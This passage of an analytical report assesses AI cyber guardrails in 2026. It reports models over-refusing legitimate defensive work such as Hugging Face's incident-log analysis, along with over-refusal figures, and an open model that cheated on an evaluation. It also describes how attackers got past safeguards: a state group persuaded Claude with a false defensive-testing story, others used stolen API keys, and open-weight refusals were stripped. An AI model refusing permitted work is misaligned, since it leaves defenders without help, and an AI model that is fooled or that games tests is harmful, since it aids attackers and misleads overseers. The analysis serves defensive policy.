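The scale would have narrowed the two sides' disagreement in June to whether to score what Amazon's researchers had obtained or what the technique might yield on harder code. Anthropic's definition, which refers to what "a single successful jailbreak" gives the attacker, doesn't settle that question.

### Who does the scoring

Anthropic's draft doesn't assign the scoring to an independent body. Researchers who find a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 can submit it for Anthropic's review through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, so the company grades failures of its own product. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent a lenient grade, because a developer can score the capability gain as zero at the start.

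In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) think developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and reports that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity. He and Barton-Cooper support the CJS scale and want other developers to join the work on it. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and statistics to be published on how often a company overrules one. In the longer term, they propose an outside organisation that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them and coordinate the fixes, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

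Barton-Cooper and Gleave find Anthropic's cyber reporting programme unusually open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and its programme for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons is much more secretive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programmes to outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5. If they are right, the episode improved the reporting of jailbreaks, and that may matter more for security than the new classifier.

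Government scoring would remove the developer's conflict of interest but could introduce others. In June, officials didn't publish a technical assessment and complained about the company's attitude as well as its model. An outside grader could more easily contradict either side, if it could see the jailbreak and test it on other models.

Anthropic has since used the four axes for Fable 5.1, but in late November it still described the version of the scale on its website as an early draft.

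## What everyday use shows about missed attacks and blocked defenders

Once a model is on sale, defenders who are wrongly refused help in a real emergency can complain the same day, but attackers who get forbidden help with a real attack have good reason to keep quiet. Most public evidence of missed attacks therefore comes from developers' reports on the misuse they have discovered.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

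In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by some Claude users, and on 13 November it published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the users belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. They persuaded Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the operation independently, against about 30 targets that included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

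*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the group had connected Claude Code to open-source penetration-testing tools. This let Claude run commands, read the results and choose the next step without waiting for a person. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure systems in several countries.

Claude's trained refusals failed because it accepted a spy's story that it couldn't check. The same kind of claim can apparently hurt honest users, since other models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused honest students more often when the students said they were authorised.

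Monitoring caught the group only after some of the break-ins. Anthropic then banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added new classifiers, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

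Most of the 832 users wanted help preparing attacks. While 560 (67%) used AI to develop malware, only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Perhaps attackers rarely wanted help with lateral movement. But Anthropic may also find malware easier to spot, since attackers often move through a network with the same login tools that its administrators use.

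Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection of dangerous accounts by Anthropic may have contributed. The score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could raise it even if attackers behaved as before.

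GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100, but it used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. A monitor that counted suspicious techniques wouldn't have singled it out. It differed in how its software chained the steps together, and Anthropic is now developing ways to detect such long autonomous sequences. These could also wrongly flag defenders, who build similar software. Cloudflare, for example, had about fifty agents at a time searching its own code.

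Almost all of this activity took place before Anthropic introduced automatic blocks on cyber requests with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The 832 accounts therefore show what people did with models that relied mainly on trained refusals and later monitoring. They are useful evidence of the demand for misuse, but they can't show how many of these users the newer blocks would have stopped.

### Attacks that Anthropic found in 2026

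Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attacks from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical of misuse.

| Attackers | What they used Claude for | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian espionage group | Phishing, data theft, and rebuilding malware whenever a security product detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted |
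| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Finding exposed credentials, then stealing data for extortion | More than a terabyte taken from one technology provider |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching security products and network devices for unknown flaws, and writing exploits | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Writing an exploit for a new flaw in WordPress, a tool for building websites | At least four websites compromised |

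Anthropic's rules prohibit nearly all of this work or restrict it to verified users. In each case, the model's refusals and any automatic blocks let at least some of it through, and Anthropic detected the misuse later. Some of the activity predates the April blocks, and the report lists model families rather than versions, so it is hard to tell how many of the cases are failures of the current safeguards.

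Two of these cases give a rough idea of how quickly Anthropic notices misuse, which the red-team tests before Fable 5's launch didn't measure. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic doesn't say what ended the use of that key, so the owner may have noticed and cancelled it before Anthropic did anything.

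Stolen keys weaken several guardrails at once. The attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, perhaps one that has already passed an identity check. That customer pays for the requests and loses access if the developer bans the account, while the attacker moves on to another key. The hacktivist rotated between several keys so that his traffic would blend in with their owners' traffic.

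Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and points to their stronger safeguards. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only about 65 days of the period, because it came out in June and was then offline for almost 19 days. The attackers may also have preferred cheaper models with weaker safeguards. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 usually answers when a Fable user openly asks for something forbidden, so it isn't clear which model Anthropic would count such a case under.

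A jailbreak that fools Fable 5's classifiers might also produce a conversation that looks harmless to a reviewer. Anthropic keeps the records for 30 days, so it has time to review them, but finding no attacks is weaker evidence about the most skilful attackers than about others.

### Why these reports give no miss rate

To calculate a miss rate, a developer would have to divide the number of attackers it missed by the total number of attackers. Threat reports contain only the attackers it caught. If Anthropic missed 92 attackers while catching these 832, its miss rate was about 10%. If it missed 832, the rate was 50%, and if it missed 7,488, the rate was 90%. The published count is compatible with all three. (The 832 aren't even all the accounts Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues selected those with enough detail to analyse.)

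A rise in bans doesn't show whether guardrails are getting better or worse, because it could come from more attacks, better detection or a stricter policy. This limit applies to any developer's threat reports, including those of OpenAI and Google.

Outside investigators can sometimes find misuse that a developer hasn't announced. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an entry in an online wiki, describes one operator who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Gambit, a security company, disclosed the campaign after recovering some of the attacker's materials. The disclosure doesn't prove that the AI companies missed the campaign, since they could have known about it and said nothing.

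If investigators found enough such cases, a developer could use them to estimate its miss rate. Suppose police and security companies independently discovered 40 attacks that used a particular model, and its developer had already caught 30 of them. The developer would seem to miss about 25% of attacks. The true rate would probably be higher, because attackers careless enough for investigators to find are also easier for the developer to find. But even a rough estimate would be more informative than a count of bans.

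### The responders at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of blocked defenders comes from the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out between 9 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The team wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the attack, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

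Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that the team first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which had to include large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data in-house.

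Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the first models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to a later Hugging Face report she quotes, the models "refused a large part of that work", so they presumably did some of it.

These blocks look like mistakes by Anthropic's published standards. The company's categories for Fable 5 list log analysis and taking malware apart as benign uses that the classifiers should allow. However, an attack log contains the same commands an attacker would send, and a classifier may react to them whatever the user has asked. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the later Opus 5, reports that the checks cover all of that model's input, including files and search results, and that any of it can trigger a fallback. A responder's harmless question can therefore be blocked because of the evidence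 attached to it.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than an outright refusal. That is true for many users, but it was little help to Hugging Face, because guardrails also blocked its requests to Opus.

It is unclear how much harm the refusals did, because Hugging Face doesn't report a delay or say how long it spent on the models that refused. It does say that AI analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to switch to an open-weight model, since sharing such models is its business. A hospital or a small manufacturer might have had nobody who could set one up during an attack.

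The case is weaker evidence for security chiefs' claim in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that attackers work without restrictions while defenders are held back. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents running without production safeguards, rather than criminals who had got past a guardrail or chosen a less restricted model.

Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises security teams to plan their forensic tools around possible refusals.

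OpenAI had started its trusted access programme in February, and Anthropic had opened its own in April. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, was therefore literally wrong when she told SecureWorld that no leading provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. But defenders have to apply to these programmes, so they are little use to those who first think of applying during a break-in. This break-in lasted about four days, and as of December Anthropic aimed to review applications within two weeks.

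### The "safety penalty"

A month later, David Bianco of Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, used the Hugging Face case in a broader argument, *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026). Bianco notes that few security teams can afford to build and run a leading model themselves, so they rent one. Its guardrails, designed for the general public, sometimes block them from unscrambling malware or understanding an exploit. Analysts then have to do the work by hand during an attack, when time matters most. Attackers can avoid this penalty by choosing a model that rarely refuses.

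Bianco thinks the penalty used to be worth accepting because hosted models were much more capable than open-weight ones. Now that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, he recommends that security teams measure how often their model refuses and either keep a fallback or use a model that doesn't refuse at all.

The advice to measure refusals is good, partly because Bianco gives no measurements himself. In his main example, he writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but that claim isn't in the company's disclosure.

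He is also only partly right that attackers face no penalty. The attackers in Anthropic's September report could all have downloaded an open-weight model, yet they put considerable effort into getting access to Claude despite its guardrails. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked. These attackers may have thought Claude was better than the alternatives, or they may have liked stolen access because someone else paid for it and took the blame.

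### What "less than 5% of sessions" can hide

These complaints seem hard to reconcile with the figure Anthropic gave when it launched Fable 5. The company said the safeguards triggered a fallback in less than 5% of sessions on average.

The figure covers more than cybersecurity. Fable 5 also sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts to copy Fable 5 by training another model on its answers. Some of the loudest complaints were about these other subjects. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* mentions users' frustration with frequent fallbacks and refusals of harmless science questions. The cyber classifiers alone must have triggered in a smaller share of sessions, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give that number.

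The 5% figure includes sessions in which the safeguards correctly stopped an attacker, so it is not a false-positive rate, although those sessions were presumably a small minority. It also counts sessions rather than people, so far more than 5% of regular users may have encountered a fallback.

Fallbacks also don't strike all users equally. Like an average false-positive rate, a low overall share can hide a very high one among security workers, as in these invented figures:

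| Kind of session | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 2,940 | 3% |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,540 | 4.5% |

If security work makes up less than 5% of all sessions, every security session could trigger a fallback and the overall figure would still hold. If it makes up 10%, at most half of security sessions could trigger one.

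The real rate among security workers is unknown, but 80% is a plausible guess because Anthropic has acknowledged that its general models' safeguards block most cyber work. The 5% figure would help a security team decide whether to rely on the model only if the company reported it separately for defensive tasks such as log analysis, patching and malware analysis.

Some blocks also have causes that testing a classifier would not reveal. In February 2026, a bug reportedly led OpenAI to wrongly flag some GPT-5.3-Codex users for cyber abuse. OpenAI appears to have fixed it soon afterwards, but until then those users could not easily tell whether the cause was a software fault or a strict policy.

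### Whether the cost has fallen

Anthropic's safeguards probably affect ordinary users less often now than at Fable 5's launch. The company expected an 85% drop in classifier triggers for Opus 5. If the same drop applied to all of Fable 5's fallbacks, fewer than one session in 100 would trigger a fallback.

Security workers may have gained much less. In CyberDualEval, the even newer Opus 5.5 itself answered little more than a third of the safe security requests. A developer can greatly reduce blocks across all its customers and still block much of the work of one small profession.

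Developers have also responded with trusted access. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* that OpenAI's Daybreak Blue closes the gap that Hugging Face's responders had encountered. He may be right, but this is one vendor's opinion. OpenAI's published figures for Daybreak Blue cover advanced offensive tasks, so they don't show how it would handle an attack log. Anthropic's Defense Access tier, introduced in October, is meant for the kind of work that its models had blocked in July.

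Hugging Face's log would make a good test of both programmes. The developers could run the same analysis with ordinary and trusted access, then compare how much of the work each model completes. The result would cover only one incident, but it would be more relevant to responders than an average over millions of unrelated conversations.

Trusted access helps in an emergency only if defenders have enrolled beforehand. Many organisations would therefore need accounts that they seldom use for their most sensitive work, and each account would need protecting. Anthropic's September report says criminals already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes.

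## What guardrails achieve once other models catch up

An attacker who can't get past the guardrails on Claude or GPT can switch to another model. Guardrails on the best models therefore protect people only from attacks that those models can carry out and the alternatives can't. The alternatives improved quickly in 2026. The most important are open-weight models, because developers lose most of their control over a model once they release its weights.

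### Why guardrails don't follow published weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can run a copy without sending requests to the company, so the company's filters, monitoring and account bans no longer apply. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the company also can't withdraw the model, because copies will keep circulating.

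Closed models can have serious weaknesses too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that testers at FAR.AI got past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. But xAI and Google can fix those models for all their users.

Trained refusals come with a model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken them. Refusal training doesn't delete the knowledge needed to answer, so the altered model is about as skilled as before.

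GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Anthropic's researchers weakened its refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities, Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against guarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But two government testers also found that the safeguards on another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. GLM-5.3 also refused almost nothing in CyberDualEval.

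Someone who steals the weights of a closed model gets the same freedom. The main difference is that defenders can prepare for an announced release, while a theft could go unnoticed and give the thief the newest model at once.

### How AISI measured the lag

AISI gave two open-weight models the same tests as earlier closed models and, for each one, looked for the closed model with the most similar results. The lag is the time between the release of that closed model and the release of the open one.

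The first test set had 70 short tasks in areas such as web hacking and cryptography, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a non-expert with some technical background to those suited to a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

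AISI also gave each model ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking. The headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits the leading open-weight model better than it fits DeepSeek's.

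AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it can't keep a long plan going, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen. In July, AISI could show only that open-weight models had caught up with closed models from February and earlier. The most important caveat was that it couldn't predict whether open-weight models would make a jump like the one in April.

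A lag measured in months also leaves out price, and the open-weight models were cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The difference between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro was much larger, at $12.50 against $0.28. An attacker could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

### Checking the estimate against later models

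CAISI, the US government's testing centre, finished its own assessment of GLM-5.2 in July and also found that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. This supports the four-month figure.

Kimi K3 came next, on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model to complete The Last Ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The 100-day gap understates the lag, because Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6 in AISI's April tests. By that measure, it was roughly level with Opus 4.6, which was five months old.

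Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, the benchmark of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so in about half of the 41 tasks. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep likewise said the same month, in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, that open-weight models could already detect flaws well but that none was close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working exploit.

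His assessment was out of date within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed full exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it released the weights about 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement.

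Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts GLM-5.3 somewhat further back. It combines results from several cyber tests into an index, on which GLM-5.3 scores where closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If we count back from August, this would put GLM-5.3 level with models from before Mythos Preview. The estimates together look like this:

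| Open-weight model | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's set of cyber tests | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Full exploits on ExploitBench | Nearly 5 months | Kumari |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months | Barry |

AISI's range has therefore held up well, including across the April jump, which AISI had declined to predict. But a single benchmark can overstate a model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the evaluation company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks but violate instructions in a separate evaluation.

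Real attacks also show a difference between open and closed models. In October, researchers disclosed PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP. An exploit that works on one server rarely works on another without changes. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that leading closed models adapted the exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models the company tested failed to. Hacktron expects the difference to narrow.

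### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

The first unguarded model arrived earlier than Anthropic had forecast. On 29 September, less than four months after the forecast, Anthropic wrote that such models "have now arrived" and gave GLM-5.3 as its example. It's too early to say whether Anthropic was right about "many other AI companies", because GLM-5.3 is only one model. OpenAI also has models at this level, but it guards them. Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's latest open-weight models did about as well as GLM-5.3 in CyberDualEval, so more companies may be close, but that study didn't compare them with Mythos Preview.

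Closed models have also kept improving. In November Anthropic followed Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2, which it says is even better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Guardrails therefore still have some use after open-weight models catch up with the model they were built for, because the developer has usually released a better model by then. They still cover whatever the newest model can do that open-weight models can't. If the lag stays the same, they will always cover the last few months of progress.

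### What defenders did with the time

Guardrails and closed programmes delay attackers, so their value depends on what defenders do during the delay. The partners in Project Glasswing used theirs to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May 2026. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. The May figures in Anthropic's update show how many of the serious flaws had reached each stage:

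| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for the model's findings directly. Even so, the table shows that finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic had good reasons to expect more soon, since many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But other maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

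Companies that fix their own code did better. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using the weaker Opus 4.7. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. These companies had staff who could change the code themselves, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers.

Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) describes an Epoch AI count of critical flaws reported by some of the largest technology companies and open-source projects. By October, they were typically reporting about 600 a month, up from a couple of dozen a few years earlier. OpenAI expected a further sharp increase. The count shows that defenders are finding far more flaws than before, but it doesn't measure how many users have installed the fixes.

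### How much time is left to install patches

By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, so that the maintainer can write a patch. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day they have a new closed model, and the patch arrives at the end of the 90 days. If an open-weight model of equal skill follows after four months, users have about 30 days to install the patch before attackers can use that model to look for the same flaw. If it follows after seven months, they have about 120 days. Flaws that defenders find later leave less time:

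| Time until an equal open-weight model | Flaw found on the first day | Flaw found 60 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (120 days) | 30 days | Patch comes 30 days too late |
| Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 (about 143 days) | 53 days | Patch comes 7 days too late |
| 7 months (210 days) | 120 days | 60 days |

These figures are only an illustration. Maintainers often need much less than 90 days, and an attacker with an equal model still has to find the same flaw. But the dates for Anthropic's open-source reports leave little margin. If the 90 days run from the report to the maintainer, the period for a flaw reported on 22 May ended on 20 August, eight days before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights. On 22 May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported. For any of these that it reported after 30 May, the 90 days ended after the weights were due.

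Thirty days is also too short for many users to install updates. Plex, which makes software for sharing films and music at home, patched a chain of four flaws in early August. Hacktron reports that about eleven weeks later, attackers were still exploiting them to install cryptocurrency miners and other malware. The attacks still worked because some users hadn't updated, and earlier access to a better model wouldn't have helped those users.

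Secrecy can also fail before a patch is ready. Security experts had suspected a weakness like PHP2Shell since 2004, but nobody could exploit it until August 2026, when researchers did so with new closed models. Sundararajan's *Black October* says that around 70% of websites reportedly run PHP, and that details of the exploit leaked well before there was a patch. Volunteers did much of the work on the fix, which at first didn't cover older versions. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch came out, but doesn't know how the attacker got the details. Defenders had used the closed models as intended, and attackers still had a few days in which nobody could install a fix.

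### When the patch helps the attacker

The 90-day calculation assumes that a patch protects people once they install it. But attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, and open-weight models make this easier.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model used about $1,000 of computing to build an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a particular web page. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian summary of the study, reports that the model succeeded on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. Every attack also relied on one unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers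 reported it.

A similar attack on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on it. So a well-defended program can resist a model of this class, at least for now. Kumari describes a successful attack on Chrome that cost $20.40, in which Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws. The difference suggests that users who install updates promptly are far safer than those who don't.

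Guardrails on closed models could not have prevented any of these attacks, because the attacker didn't use a closed model. Mozilla could have prevented most of them by delivering its fixes as soon as it published them. These attacks make the 30 or 120 days look optimistic. Once attackers have a capable open-weight model, users may have only a day or two after a fix becomes visible, however long ago defenders found the flaw.

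### Protections inside the weights

A developer could try to publish a model that can't help attackers much even after they retrain it. The three main approaches all have to deal with the overlap between hacking and ordinary programming.

The simplest approach is to remove documents about a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model never learns it and an attacker has no hidden knowledge to recover. Anthropic has tried this with information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But everyone then gets the same reduced model, and a developer that also wants a full version for vetted experts has to pay for a second training run.

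Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible way around this cost, a method called GRAM that AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of a model and divides them into modules, one for each dangerous subject. The model learns from general text in the usual way. When the text is about cybersecurity, for example, training freezes the general parameters and changes only the cybersecurity module. The model can use its general knowledge to understand the text, but what it learns from the text stays in the module. The developer can then delete the module from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for trusted users. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions.

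The researchers tested GRAM on cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the matching ability about as well as filtering the training data, without making the model worse at other things. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the model on a small amount of harmful data, and GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. Knowledge suppressed after training with an "unlearning" method was easy to restore.

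These results are promising but far from showing that the method would stop a hacker. The researchers measured how well a model predicts the next word in texts on each subject, and didn't test whether it could find a flaw or write an exploit. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will. The method also wouldn't help if someone stole the version of the model with all its modules.

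The third approach is tamper-resistant training, which leaves the model's general abilities alone but trains it to resist later changes. The developer typically simulates attempts to restore a dangerous ability and adjusts the parameters until those attempts fail. But an attacker can try a kind of retraining that the developer didn't simulate, with as much time as he likes and no risk of a ban. Anthropic's post compares GRAM with filtering and unlearning but not with this approach. Still, the failure of unlearning shows that an ability can seem to be gone when it is only suppressed, and that could also happen here.

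Cybersecurity is probably the hardest subject for all three. A model can program well without knowing how to grow a virus, but if it understands how memory errors happen, it already knows much of what it takes to exploit them. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. It avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, but the model still wrote working browser exploits in more than half of its trials, which suggests that hacking is one of these abilities. Filtering out hacking manuals might remove some specialised knowledge, but a model that programs well enough could work out much of it on its own.

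Developers of open-weight models also have little commercial reason to make their models worse at programming, which is one of their main uses. AISI thinks combining several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, but says no current approach guarantees safety.

### Whether guardrails still slow most attackers

Guardrails may be worth keeping even if they only slow down the many attackers who lack the skill to set up another model or find a good jailbreak.

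*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined less skilled attackers in a randomised trial of 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Everyone attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. On the easiest attack, AI raised the share who finished by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with more technical experience. However, most of the differences in the study were too small to rule out chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

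Refusals slowed some people down. Half of the people with AI encountered one, and 40% of those, or about one AI user in five, needed at least three more messages to deal with it. But the trial had no group with an unguarded model, so we don't know how many people would have succeeded if the models had never refused. The models of 2025 may not have been good enough to get a novice through a difficult attack even without refusals.

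*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, supports that explanation. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. AISI rated GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 on short tasks, so novices could probably get similar help from an open-weight model by June. RAND didn't test that, and its challenges had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

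So guardrails on the best closed models no longer stop beginners from carrying out basic attacks. They may still matter for difficult work, such as adapting the PHP exploit to new servers. Attackers' behaviour suggests that they find closed models worth some extra effort. According to Mother Jones, The Information reported in October that hackers had largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America with models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). The hackers would have had little reason to get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude if open-weight models had been just as useful. But those safeguards failed, and the case also shows that attackers can combine models and send each step to whichever one will do it.

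### Whether guardrails mainly burden defenders

David Bianco of Cisco Talos took the opposite view in August, arguing that guardrails now hold back defenders who follow the rules more than attackers who don't. His argument gets stronger with every open-weight release. If GLM-5.3 will write an exploit for a known flaw, an attacker loses almost nothing when a closed model refuses. A defender loses more if they aren't allowed to send confidential code to an unfamiliar model or have no staff to run one.

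This is an argument for loosening guardrails as open-weight models improve, rather than for removing them. Anthropic already applies this idea in its policies. Its rules for Claude Fable 5 treated a search for flaws as less risky if other models could find the same ones, and its severity ratings for jailbreaks fall as other tools catch up. Applying the idea consistently would mean testing each new open-weight model and unblocking the tasks it can do reliably, while keeping the newest abilities restricted. Developers would then block fewer defenders and lose little security, provided attackers can use the open-weight model just as easily. That won't always be true, since running a model with 320 billion parameters takes powerful hardware, or a hosting company that may have its own rules.

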